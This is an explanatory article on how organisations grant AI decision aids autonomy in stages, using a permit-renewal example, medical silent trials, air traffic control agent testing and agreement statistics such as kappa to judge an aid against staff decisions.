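# How AI decision aids earn autonomy by shadowing human decision-makers

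## What it means for a decision aid to earn autonomy

A decision aid is an AI system that produces an answer to a case that a member of staff would otherwise decide, such as an insurance claim, a prescription or a permit application. Some organisations give such a system no power at first. They run it beside their staff, compare its answers with theirs, and let it act with less supervision as its record grows. An aid that gains independence this way has earned its autonomy, because the organisation gathered evidence about its answers before letting it act on them.

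Five stages of independence cover most of the range between a system that nobody relies on and one that nobody checks. Each stage is defined by who acts on a case and who checks.

### One renewal, five stages

Suppose a permit office decides 1,000 renewals a month and refuses 5% of them. A café owner applies to renew her permit for tables on the pavement. The office requires insurance for the whole permit year, which ends on 30 September. Her certificate gives the expiry date as 03/11, meaning 3 November, so her cover is long enough. The aid reads the date as 11 March and outputs "refuse". The effect of this mistake on her depends on which stage of autonomy the aid has reached.

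In shadow running, the aid answers live cases, but the staff deciding them do not see its answers, which have no effect on the outcome. For example, an officer reads a café owner's certificate and sends the permit. The aid's answer, "refuse", is logged, and an analyst later finds the disagreement.

Under prior approval, the aid proposes a decision and a person must approve it before it takes effect. The officer now opens a file with a proposed refusal at the top. She catches the mistake if she reads the certificate herself. But if she accepts the proposal without checking, she signs the refusal letter and the café loses its tables. Psychologists call such errors automation bias.

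Under retrospective review, the aid sends the refusal first and an officer checks every case afterwards, say within two working days. She finds the error and withdraws the letter, but the café owner has had the refusal for two days and may have acted on it. This is the biggest of the steps up, because from here on a person can only repair the aid's mistakes after it has acted.

Under sampled review, the aid acts and an officer checks only a share of the cases. If she draws one file in ten at random, there is a 90% chance that she never opens the café owner's. At the last stage, there are no routine checks. The refusal stands unless the owner appeals or the aid escalates the case, handing it to a person instead of deciding it. The office still keeps its logs and can switch the aid off.

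The table also shows roughly how much officer time each stage takes, assuming 12 minutes to decide a renewal from scratch and 9 minutes to check the aid's answer properly.

| Stage | Who acts | Who checks | Who sees the aid's answer | Officer hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Officer | An analyst compares the two answers later | The analyst only | 200, plus the comparison |
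| Prior approval | Officer, on the aid's proposal | The same officer, before anything happens | The officer | 150 |
| Retrospective review | Aid | An officer, every case, afterwards | The applicant, then the officer | 150 |
| Sampled review (one in ten) | Aid | An officer, 100 cases, afterwards | The applicant; the officer in sampled cases | 15 |
| No routine check | Aid | Nobody, unless someone appeals or the aid escalates | The applicant | Appeals and escalations only |

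On these figures, moving from prior approval to retrospective review saves no staff time, but it is faster for applicants, most of whom get their permit within minutes. The office saves staff time only when it stops checking every decision. Medicine has the same problem. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) cites studies in which doctors had to spend considerable time verifying AI-drafted reports, even when the drafts were good, because the doctors remained accountable for them. The remaining hoped-for benefit is better access, since an office with 185 hours to spare can clear its backlog or take on applicants it used to keep waiting.

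### The same aid at any stage

The aid in the story went through all five stages without needing to change, and it kept its weakness in handling ambiguous dates throughout. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) builds its framework on this separation between capability and autonomy. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as answering) to operate without its user's involvement. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can have high autonomy on a simple, well-bounded task.

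Their five levels take their names from the role left to the user:

- An operator plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any point.
- A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent does most of the planning and the work. The user can ask for changes but may have no means of taking over.
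- An approver hears from the agent only when it cannot proceed, lacks a password or wants a signature for a consequential action.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

To show that the levels are a matter of design, Feng and colleagues sketch how one agent would behave at each level, with the same model, tools and request (explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022). When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user is reading. When the user is an approver, it picks the datasets and asks only for login details and a yes or no on the report's format. When the user is an observer, it delivers the report without asking for anything. They did not test this in an experiment, but the illustration does establish that the levels are coherent choices for a single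 system.

The roles do not match the permit office's stages exactly, and "approver" is the term most likely to confuse. An officer who must approve every renewal is not an approver in Feng and colleagues' sense, since they list approval before actions among the controls of the lowest level. Their approver would be an officer who signs only refusals, while approvals go out automatically. Shadow running has no place on their scale because nobody uses the output. Retrospective and sampled review fall below the observer level, where the person cannot reverse anything. The roles describe what a person does while the work is going on, but the stages also cover what happens to a decision afterwards, which matters just as much for an office that issues binding letters.

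*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) instead treats autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which researchers could measure in the system itself. By this definition, an aid that gains autonomy has become better at something, whereas by Feng and colleagues' definition the aid may not have changed at all and the organisation has only reduced its control. Feng and colleagues' definition suits the permit office, because it is the office's knowledge of the aid that grows between shadow running and sampled review.

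Capability still limits autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent first with no help, then with approvals only, then with consultation, and so on until it passes a set success threshold. This identifies the least human involvement the agent needs to do the job well enough. An organisation can choose more involvement than that, but choosing less means accepting a success rate below its own threshold.

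### From undersea vehicles to junior doctors

The idea of grading automation dates back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which studied how people steer remote underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. Its ten levels run from a human doing everything to a machine doing the whole task without direction. Much like Feng and colleagues' levels, they describe a range of design options.

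Medical training offers a closer parallel for moving along such a scale on the strength of evidence. Medical educators break a job into "entrustable professional activities", such as a lumbar puncture in a child, and ask whether they can trust the trainee to do each one unsupervised. *Entrustment as Assessment* (Ten Cate, 2016) stresses that this decision combines a judgment of the trainee's ability with the grant of a right to act. Passing the exam does not by itself confer that right. A scale for radiation technologists in Taiwan, which appears in *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)*, closely resembles the permit office's stages. The trainee first watches, then acts alongside a supervisor, then acts while a supervisor checks all items, then acts while the supervisor checks only the key items, and finally works independently.

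In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), including ten Cate, applied the method to AI tools in medical schools. They propose judging a tool on its ability, integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) identify a weakness in this approach in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*. They argue that an AI system, unlike a trainee, doesn't learn from a supervisor's correction or bear moral responsibility for the outcome, and that it may get worse without warning when its maker updates the model.

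The first point needs a qualification, since developers can use logged corrections to revise a system. But the old record then describes the old system, not the revised one. Doing fifty good lumbar punctures probably makes a junior doctor better, but an unchanged aid that has answered 5,000 renewals is exactly as good as it was on the first morning, so its answers are useful only for measuring how good it is.

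### Too early, or too late

The office can make the mistake of granting autonomy too early or of holding a good aid back. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call the underlying failures misuse, when people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse, when they reject what it can do. Patil and colleagues describe the institutional versions, in which institutions assume either that a technology's momentum makes its adoption inevitable or that uncertainty justifies doing nothing.

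Suppose the aid gets 1% of renewals wrong, or ten a month. If the officer reviews a sample of one in ten, she will find one of those errors in an average month. The other nine stand unless somebody complains, and complaints will mostly reveal wrongful refusals, because a café owner who loses her tables has reason to appeal and a trader whose permit should have lapsed does not. Keeping the same aid at prior approval takes 135 more officer hours a month than sampled review. This lengthens queues, and people rarely trace the delay to a decision about software.

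Requiring human approval does not guarantee safety. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and attack software, argues that a person who must approve every action at high volume grows complacent and catches fewer errors than an audit of samples from a well-bounded system would. Feng and colleagues conclude that if a user can let an agent proceed with one simple approval, the risk is similar to that of an agent that needs no approval.

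*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also lists conditions that justify more autonomy: the action is reversible, there is a measured, independent way to tell whether it was right, the decision cannot wait for a competent review, the volume would turn review into rubber-stamping, and delay helps an attacker. The café's renewal meets the first condition fairly well and could meet the second if the insurer will confirm dates. But the renewal can wait for a competent review, and there is no attacker, so the argument for autonomy in cyber defence only partly applies to the permit office. The office's case rests on volume and the harm of making people wait, which is a reasonable case but leaves time to collect evidence first.

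### Trust as a feeling and trust as a permission

*Trust Us*, a paper on the vocabulary of the field, separates two often-cited senses of "trust" in a system. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, while the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) treat it as an intention to rely. The paper connects the two by proposing that a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. An officer may think well of the aid and still intend to read every refusal herself, because a refusal can close a business.

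Both of these are states of a person, and they change with experience. An Anthropic study of its coding agent Claude Code, reported by Digital Watch in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced users let the agent run for long stretches without approving each step, but interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. That may be sensible, but it makes the agent's autonomy depend on how comfortable each user feels. Clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* wanted a firmer test, close to a professional probation. One senior cardiologist said the system would have to be shown to be safe on his hospital's own patients.

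Zabolotnii and colleagues want trust to mean something narrower, namely which actions the evidence so far entitles a system to take. The permit office might record this as a short entry in a register: from 1 March, the aid may approve applications for pavement tables where nothing has changed since last year, and an officer checks each approval within two working days. The head of licensing would sign the entry on the strength of a named set of cases. This permission stays the same however much officers like or dislike the aid, and it does not allow the aid to refuse anyone.

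Software can enforce such an entry. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the systems built around language models, treats the level of autonomy as a setting that an operator can adjust by task, tool and organisational policy. Shahid, Suttie and Black's *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a draft standard from the firm Brightbeam AI, would make shadow, trial and production modes explicit in the shared record of the work. Feng and colleagues go further and propose certificates from an outside body that cap an agent's level of autonomy. A change to the model, its tools or its surroundings can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then renew it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also requires a record of who made each increase in autonomy.

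### What a decision to extend autonomy must settle

Before the head of licensing signs, the office has these questions to answer, and each depends on those before it:

1. Did the aid answer real cases under real conditions, while the officers decided without seeing its answers?
2. How closely do its answers match the officers' decisions, given that an aid which approved everything would match 95% of them?
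3. Where the two differ, or agree and are both wrong, what should count as the correct answer?
4. Once officers see the aid's answers, do they still find its errors?
5. If they do not, what arrangement of the work would keep their judgment independent?
6. How many cases, and how many refusals among them, justify a step up?
7. Who decides on the step, and under what written rules? (Utah's pilots of AI prescribing offer a working case.)
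8. Which renewals may the aid decide alone, and what would make it lose that right?
9. How much of this has anyone shown to work?

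## Running the aid in shadow

A shadow run gives the permit office answers that the aid produced under real working conditions, which the office can then compare with its officers' decisions. In medicine, this is called a silent trial. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that a test on old files is a poor substitute because live data reflect the true mix of cases, the variation in how staff collect data, and the habits of the workplace, any of which the training data may lack.

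### Setting up the run

The office first freezes the aid's model, the model's instructions, the software that reads scanned documents, and any threshold for recommending refusal, because changing any of these can change the answers. This is hardest when the model belongs to a supplier. *Large language models for ophthalmic examination understanding*, a review of language models that interpret eye examinations, warns that suppliers update commercial models continuously, so two studies may evaluate different systems under the same name. If the permit office's supplier updates the model in week six of twelve, the office has short records of two different aids, and an average across both doesn't describe either one. The office should ask for a dated version that the supplier agrees not to change. It can also resubmit a fixed set of test files every week to check whether the answers have changed.

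Next, the aid must read only what was in the file when the officer opened it. Suppose she opens the café owner's file at 10:12, hesitates over the date 03/11, rings the insurer and types a note that cover runs to 3 November. If an analyst runs the aid on the day's files overnight, the aid reads her note and approves the renewal. The log records a correct answer to a case that the aid would have got wrong without the note. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, and it's easy to miss because it makes the results look good. Case files contain many similar traces, such as a status field that changes to "refusal drafted" or a refund that only unsuccessful applicants receive.

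The simplest protection is to copy the file when the officer opens it and give the aid that copy. The officer can still phone the insurer and the aid can't, but the comparison is fair if the aid wouldn't be able to make calls in actual use either. The copy must keep any gaps in the file, because live data can arrive late or incomplete, and an aid that has only read finished files may do badly on unfinished ones.

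The officer must then decide without learning the aid's answer. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation of software that prioritises abnormal chest X-rays. Neither radiologists nor other clinicians could see the outputs, and the evaluators reviewed them afterwards. Hiding the answer on the screen may not be enough. If the permit office's software moves likely refusals to the top of the queue, officers will soon work out that the aid's answer for those applications is probably a refusal.

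Keeping the aid's output secret becomes uncomfortable when the aid is right and the officer is wrong. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for a life-threatening reaction to infection, notes that silent running complicates informed consent, since the model may produce a warning that somebody could have acted on. The permit office will face a milder version of this problem when the analyst finds that an officer has renewed a permit for a trader with no insurance. The office should decide beforehand who corrects such mistakes. It could correct them through the complaints desk once the log for that case has closed, without telling the officer where the correction came from. A hospital can't wait that long when a patient is in danger, so it has to intervene and accept that doing so will spoil the comparison for that patient.

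For each case the office logs both decisions, with times and reasons. The café owner's entry might look like this:

| Entry | Officer | Aid |
|---|---|---|
| File opened | 10:12 | 10:12, from a copy |
| Answer | Approve, 10:24 | Refuse, 10:12 |
| Reason | Insured until 3 November | Insurance ends 11 March |
| Evidence | Certificate and call to insurer | Certificate |
| What happened next | Permit sent; any complaints go here | Nothing, because nobody acted on the answer |

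Without the reasons, the office would know that the two disagreed but not that the aid had swapped the day and the month. Reasons also expose answers that match by luck. If the officer refuses a trader over unpaid fees and the aid refuses him because it misread a date, their answers match even though the aid made a mistake. A language model's stated reason may not reflect what produced its answer, so the log should also keep the values the aid extracted from each document. Cases where the aid crashed, timed out or escalated must stay in the log too. If the analyst drops them as technical faults, the record covers only the cases the aid could handle.

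The run should end when it has covered the kinds of case the aid will handle, rather than after a set time. Twelve weeks from January would give the permit office nearly 3,000 renewals but perhaps no Christmas-market stalls. The office can list the kinds that matter (foreign insurance certificates, businesses that have changed hands, seasonal stalls) and count them as they arrive. How many of each it needs is a question of sample size that comes later. For rare kinds, it can write test files with known answers and score them separately from the live cases. Similarly, the orthopaedic guide calls for documented tests on deliberately difficult inputs, such as scans badly distorted by metal implants, before a system leaves the silent stage.

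### The kidney model that flagged everyone

The best-documented example of a useful shadow run comes from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that develops when urine doesn't drain properly. The swelling resolves by itself in some infants but needs surgery in others. Telling them apart takes years of ultrasounds and sometimes tests that involve radiation and a catheter. The model used early ultrasound images to estimate whether the kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery.

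The model had an AUROC of 0.90 when the team tested it on a random fifth of its original data. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

The first silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Clinicians treated their patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions from the images taken at each visit. The AUROC fell to 0.50. At the threshold the team had set, the model flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed, including the 387 that weren't.

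The main cause of the model's poor performance was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and running both through the same cropping and normalising steps had not removed the difference. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before feeding them in, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, because the new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average against 61, and the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted. But a version of the model that took account of age and side reached an AUROC of only 0.51.

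That figure came from the same cases the team had used to find the fault, so it was weak evidence that the repair would work for new patients. Kwong and colleagues therefore retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it reached 0.91. The permit office would also need a second run if it taught its aid to read ambiguous dates.

Even 0.91 doesn't show how the model performs at the threshold where a hospital would act, which is what the hospital most needs to know. After the repair, the model caught 98% of the obstructed kidneys in the first trial but cleared only 32% of the unobstructed ones, so about 263 of those 387 would still have been flagged. In the second trial it caught 97% and cleared 54%. That's a large improvement, but a clinic that sent every flagged child for further tests would still test nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys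 unnecessarily.

The trials also show that how long a trial runs is a poor guide to how well it covers different kinds of cases. The original data included 60 kidneys from children over five. Five months of the first trial added one and the second trial added six, so together they provide very little evidence about older children.

Hiding the predictions mattered for the scoring as well as for the patients' safety. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child went on to have surgery. Had the surgeons seen the predictions, a high score might have prompted an operation, and the operation would then have counted as proof that the score was right. (Whether a surgeon's decision is a good yardstick in the first place is a separate problem.)

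Other silent trials have often measured less. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a scoping review of them by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues in *Nature Health*. The review found that hospitals vary hugely in how they run these trials and what they measure. Some reported statistics with no clinical use, and others reported the bare minimum, without details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines exist. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a separate review of AI oversight after deployment, reaches a similar view of the method. Several of the people involved are now writing guidance through CANAIRI, a collaboration whose founding paper, *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), argues for evaluating AI locally. The Toronto case supports that argument, since it shows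 that a model can fail in the hospital that built it just because a file format changed.

The permit office learns rather little when a supplier says that its aid has "completed a shadow run", so the office should ask to see the log.

### What a record without consequences leaves out

A well-run shadow trial shows how good the aid's answers are. The office wants to know what will happen when people use those answers, and the trial leaves out three parts of that.

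Most obviously, a shadow record can't show how staff will respond to the aid's proposals. Suppose it shows that the aid gets ten renewals a month wrong. Officers who must approve each proposal before it goes out will catch most of the ten if they check as carefully as they now check every file, but none if they sign whatever appears. They might also overrule the aid where it was right and add errors of their own. The NHS X-ray study correctly says that its design eliminated the risk of automation bias. This kept patients safe during the trial, but it also meant that the study couldn't measure how much automation bias there would be once radiologists saw the outputs.

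Staff also learn by using a tool, and they can't do that while it runs hidden in shadow. Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), an article by a researcher who has interviewed controllers, quotes one as saying that controllers were nervous when automated collision alerts arrived, but soon gained confidence and learned the few situations in which the predictions were wrong. An office's results after launch may therefore be better or worse than its shadow record suggests.

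Applicants will change too. During the shadow run they deal only with officers, so they have no reason to tailor their applications to a machine. If the office later lets the aid approve renewals where nothing has changed since last year, traders will notice that ticking the "no changes" box brings a permit within minutes, and some will tick it even after adding four tables. Agents who file renewals for dozens of cafés will notice sooner. Faster decisions may also attract applications from people who used to think the wait wasn't worth it. Going live can therefore shift the mix of cases away from the one the office sampled, and no amount of shadow running would reveal that shift.

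Finally, the office can't see the results of decisions it never carried out. If the aid would have renewed a permit that the officer refused, the tables never appear on the pavement, so the lack of complaints and accidents doesn't show whether the aid was right. If the aid would have refused a café that the officer approved, the owner has no refusal to appeal.

Researchers can recover some of this from existing records. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on designing medical AI around patient outcomes, recommends silent trials that measure an early outcome linked to the one that matters. It also recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses past decisions to estimate the results of a different way of deciding.

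One common form of off-policy evaluation works by reweighting. Suppose officers renew 80% of permits with one noise complaint on file and refuse the other 20%, and the difference depends only on who was on duty. To estimate what would happen if the aid renewed all of them, the analyst takes the results of the renewed permits and weights each by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so that they also represent the refused ones. The method fails where officers always refuse. If they refuse every application without insurance, the probability of renewal is zero, the weight would be 1/0, and there are no renewed permits to learn from. It also fails if officers were responding to something that isn't in the file. Unfortunately, the method is least useful for clear refusals, where a wrong approval could do the most harm.

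Shadowing is still fairly easy in the permit office because most of its cases are separate. If the aid and the officer disagree about one café, the next file is usually the same either way. There are exceptions, since two cafés may want the same stretch of pavement, and this year's decision goes into next year's file. In other jobs, one different decision changes what comes after it.

### Air traffic control

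An air traffic controller instructs aircraft to climb, descend, turn or change speed. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the level of another, and the controller turns the second so that it passes behind the first. An AI agent running in shadow would have kept the first aircraft low instead. A minute later, the agent receives radar data showing the second aircraft on its new heading, a situation that the agent's own choice would not have created.

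The evaluators can continue by giving the agent the real traffic picture at every step and asking what it would do next. This tests each instruction separately but doesn't show where the agent's own plan would lead, and the controller keeps resolving situations that the agent would have had to handle. Alternatively, the evaluators can let the agent's instructions take effect in a simulator. The agent then has to deal with the results of its choices, but those results are only as realistic as the simulator.

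Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a simulator for this purpose. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual copy of the airspace managed by the London Area Control Centre, which draws on more than 20 million recorded flights and a live data feed. Aircraft outside the agent's sector follow their real paths. Once an aircraft comes under the agent's control, the simulator simulates its movements until it leaves the airspace.

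The simulator has to predict how each aircraft would have flown. In a test on a week of real traffic, its single best prediction for descending Boeing 737-800s was wrong by 566 feet per minute on average, against 1,009 for a standard industry model. Over two minutes, even the smaller error adds up to more than the 1,000 feet of vertical separation that trainee controllers must keep. Pepper and colleagues therefore generate a range of plausible flights and test the agent on them. This can show whether an instruction is safe across that range, but not what would have happened on the day. In this replay mode the surrounding traffic also can't react to the agent. The controllers in neighbouring sectors were responding to the real flights, so the recording can't show how they would have responded if the agent handed over an aircraft late. The simulator does let people control the neighbouring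 sectors, which would help with this.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project adapted NATS's five-month basic course for human trainees, including its exam, to grade the agents. Developers can use about 30 practice exercises, but the exam exercises stay hidden from the agents. In the exam, an agent controls three half-hour simulations while an instructor writes a report on each. An assessor then grades the agent satisfactory or unsatisfactory in safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. It must be satisfactory in all four to pass.

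Neither agent passed. In January 2025 Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, was unsatisfactory in everything. Falcon, which searches for efficient flight paths, satisfied only in coordination. The developers revised Hawk in response to the assessor's comments, and in August it satisfied in everything except safety. (If it sat the same exercises again, some of the gain may reflect coaching for that exam.)

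The safety grade shows why the project used human examiners. Hawk had kept its aircraft the required distance apart throughout, and a score based on outcomes would have passed it. But the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Trainees learn to issue instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, and Hawk had sometimes relied on events going as planned. The examiners' judgment also has limits, because they do not always agree. When at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs by trainees and agents, their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. That is far above chance, and they were as consistent about the agents as about the humans.

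An exam on invented traffic is not a shadow run, but the project has planned shadow runs too. The magazine Aerospace America describes "shadow mode live trials" in which the agent would instruct digital aircraft while human controllers handled the real ones, so that researchers could compare the two. NATS's research lead, Richard Cannon, told IBTimes UK that the aim was to run these trials by the end of the project in 2026. The original aim went further. The University of Exeter announced research towards an AI system that would control a section of airspace in live trials.

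There's no sign that any live shadow trial has happened. Carvell and colleagues report agent results from the simulator, and Pepper and colleagues exclude live deployment from the scope of their work. The Stuff article, from August 2026, describes the project's progress without mentioning a live trial, and says NATS intends to keep humans in the loop for the foreseeable future. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) says the details of how agents might be deployed remain unspecified, and sketches two possibilities. In one, the agent recommends instructions and the controller accepts or rejects them. In the other, the agent controls the sector and the controller steps in when necessary.

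Both would put the agent's answers in front of controllers, so the project is studying that separately. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports studies of how controllers judge different ways of making Hawk's and Falcon's decisions understandable. One display shows the aircraft that Falcon is taking into account and the path it plans for the aircraft it is about to instruct. Seeing the plan gives a controller a better chance of spotting a bad one, but a shadow run can't test whether she does because it hides the plan from her.

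## Rating the aid's answers against staff decisions

The shadow run leaves the permit office with two answers to every renewal, the officer's and the aid's. With two possible verdicts the answers can combine in four ways, and the analyst starts by counting each. Here is a month's count for one candidate, aid B:

| | Officer refused | Officer approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid refused | 40 | 40 | 80 |
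| Aid approved | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The agreement rate is the share of files where the verdicts match. Here that is 40 plus 910 out of 1,000, or 95%. This rate alone doesn't show that the aid is good, because aid A, which approves every application without reading it, also scores 95% by matching the officers on the 950 renewals they approved.

Medical laboratories have this problem when they compare a new test with an established one on mostly healthy patients. Westgard, a training site for laboratories, splits the agreement figure into one percentage for positive results and another for negative ones. If a refusal counts as a positive result, aid B agrees with 80% of the officers' refusals (40 of 50) and 96% of their approvals (910 of 950). Aid A agrees with none of the refusals and all of the approvals.

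The table's rows also show how often the officers agreed with an aid's refusals. Aid B refused 80 applications, but the officers had refused only 40 of those, so half of its refusal letters would have gone to people an officer had approved. The same four counts would help anyone interpret the agreement figures from Utah's prescribing pilots.

### Agreement beyond chance

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to allow for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

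kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the aid and the officers would agree if each kept their own refusal rate but refused files at random. Aid B refuses 8% of files and the officers refuse 5%. Both would approve 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.874 of the files and both would refuse 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, so they would agree on 0.878 by chance. Their actual agreement is 0.95, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) = 0.072 / 0.122, or about 0.59. This means Aid B's agreement with the officers is 59% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

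Aid A approves everything, so its chance agreement with the officers is 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Its observed agreement is also 0.95, so its kappa is 0.

Kappa depends on how common refusals are, so it is hard to compare between offices. If aid B moved to a city that refuses half of its renewals, and still matched 80% of refusals and 96% of approvals, its kappa would rise to 0.76. A supplier's kappa from another city may therefore be little help in predicting how its aid would do here.

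### What each mistake costs

Kappa also doesn't account for who is harmed by a mistake. Suppose a third candidate, aid C, finds only 23 of the 50 refusals but wrongly refuses just three other applicants. Its kappa is 0.59, the same as aid B's.

| | Aid A | Aid B | Aid C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer refused, aid approved | 50 | 10 | 27 |
| Officer approved, aid refused | 0 | 40 | 3 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% | 97% |
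| Kappa | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Cost if a wrongful refusal counts 5 and a wrongful approval 1 | 50 | 210 | 42 |
| Cost if a wrongful refusal counts 1 and a wrongful approval 5 | 250 | 90 | 138 |

A café owner who is wrongly refused loses her tables and perhaps her summer trade. If the office wrongly approves an uninsured trader, a passer-by who trips over the tables has nobody to claim from. If the office thinks a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful approval, aid B is the worst of the three, and even an aid that reads nothing would do less harm. With the weights reversed, aid B is the best.

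B makes 37 more wrongful refusals than C and 17 fewer wrongful approvals, so it's the better aid only if a wrongful approval does more than about 2.2 times (37 / 17) as much harm as a wrongful refusal. The office should decide how much harm it thinks each error does relative to the other before it sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose the ratio that favours the aid it has already paid for. It can also weight individual cases, since losing a permit matters more to a café that trades all year than to a stall that trades on two weekends.

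These costs assume that the officer was right every time. That is a convenient starting point, but the office will have to check it.

### Graded answers

Some decisions have more than two outcomes. For example, an officer may be able to approve a renewal, approve it for fewer tables, or refuse it. If the officer approves, the disagreement is smaller when the aid would cut two tables than when it would refuse, but unweighted kappa counts both disagreements the same.

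Weighted kappa charges each disagreement by its size. In the common quadratic version, the charge is the square of the number of steps between the answers, so approval against fewer tables costs 1 and approval against refusal costs 4. The formula becomes:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed charge / average charge expected by chance)

Suppose the officers and the aid each approve 60 of 100 renewals, cut the tables for 30 and refuse 10. If they assigned these answers at random, they would be expected to differ by one step on 42% of files and by two steps on 12%. With a penalty of 1 for one step and 4 for two, the average penalty would be 0.42 × 1 + 0.12 × 4 = 0.90. If they actually disagree on 20 files, always by one step, the average penalty is 0.20 and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.78. If ten of those 20 disagreements are two steps apart instead, the average penalty rises to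 0.50 and weighted kappa falls to 0.44. Plain kappa is 0.63 in both cases.

With only two verdicts, all disagreements are the same size, so weighted and unweighted kappa are equal. Quadratic weights also penalize an answer that is too harsh as much as one that is too lenient by the same amount. An office that uses weighted kappa still needs its own table rating how serious each kind of error is.

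### Rating the reasons

The log from the shadow run also includes the aid's and the officer's reasons in free text. One shortcut for comparing them is to measure their similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, scored free text this way when testing whether a language model can replace a human annotator (a person who labels data). The texts were short descriptions of pictures made from tangram pieces. The results depended heavily on the embedding model. People's descriptions of the same picture had an average similarity of 0.28 under one embedding model and 0.78 under another. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash passed the test with two of the four embedding models and failed with the other two.

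The shortcut would probably do worse in the permit office, where "insured until 3 November" and "insured until 11 March" are worded almost identically but lead to opposite decisions. It's safer for a person to record which rule each reason relies on, which fact it cites, and whether the document supports that fact. The analyst should first put all the reasons into one plain format, so that the person rating them can't tell the aid's from the officer's.

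The verdict and the reason then get separate scores. Suppose aid B and the officers relied on the same rule and the same fact in 34 of their 40 shared refusals. In the other six, the aid was right to refuse the applicant but gave the wrong grounds, which would give the applicant a good appeal and force the office to start again.

It also helps to score the aid separately on each rule. When Calderon and colleagues had models rate photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on colour features, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. The permit office's aid might likewise read fee accounts well and street plans badly, and a single score would hide the difference.

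### How far officers agree with one another

To judge whether a kappa of 0.59 is good, an office needs to know how well two officers would agree on the same files. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual humans also disagree with the majority of their colleagues, so even a human wouldn't get a perfect score.

Across 20 datasets, chance-corrected agreement between people ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. The highest figure came from a dataset about loneliness, where the models did badly. Replacing one of three human answers with the best model's answer cut agreement to 0.61. That would have looked excellent on several of the other datasets, where people agreed with each other at 0.3 or less.

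To measure how often its own officers agree, the permit office can give a random set of files to a different officer, who decides them without seeing the original decision or the aid's answer. Officers who have seen the aid's answer may be swayed by it, which inflates agreement. Suppose the two officers each refuse 50 files in 1,000 and have 40 refusals in common. They agree on 98% of files. The agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so their kappa is 0.79, well above aid B's 0.59.

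If the kappa between officers were 0.60, aid B would match an officer about as well as another officer does. But many refusals would then depend on which officer handled the file, so the office should probably clarify its rules before automating anything.

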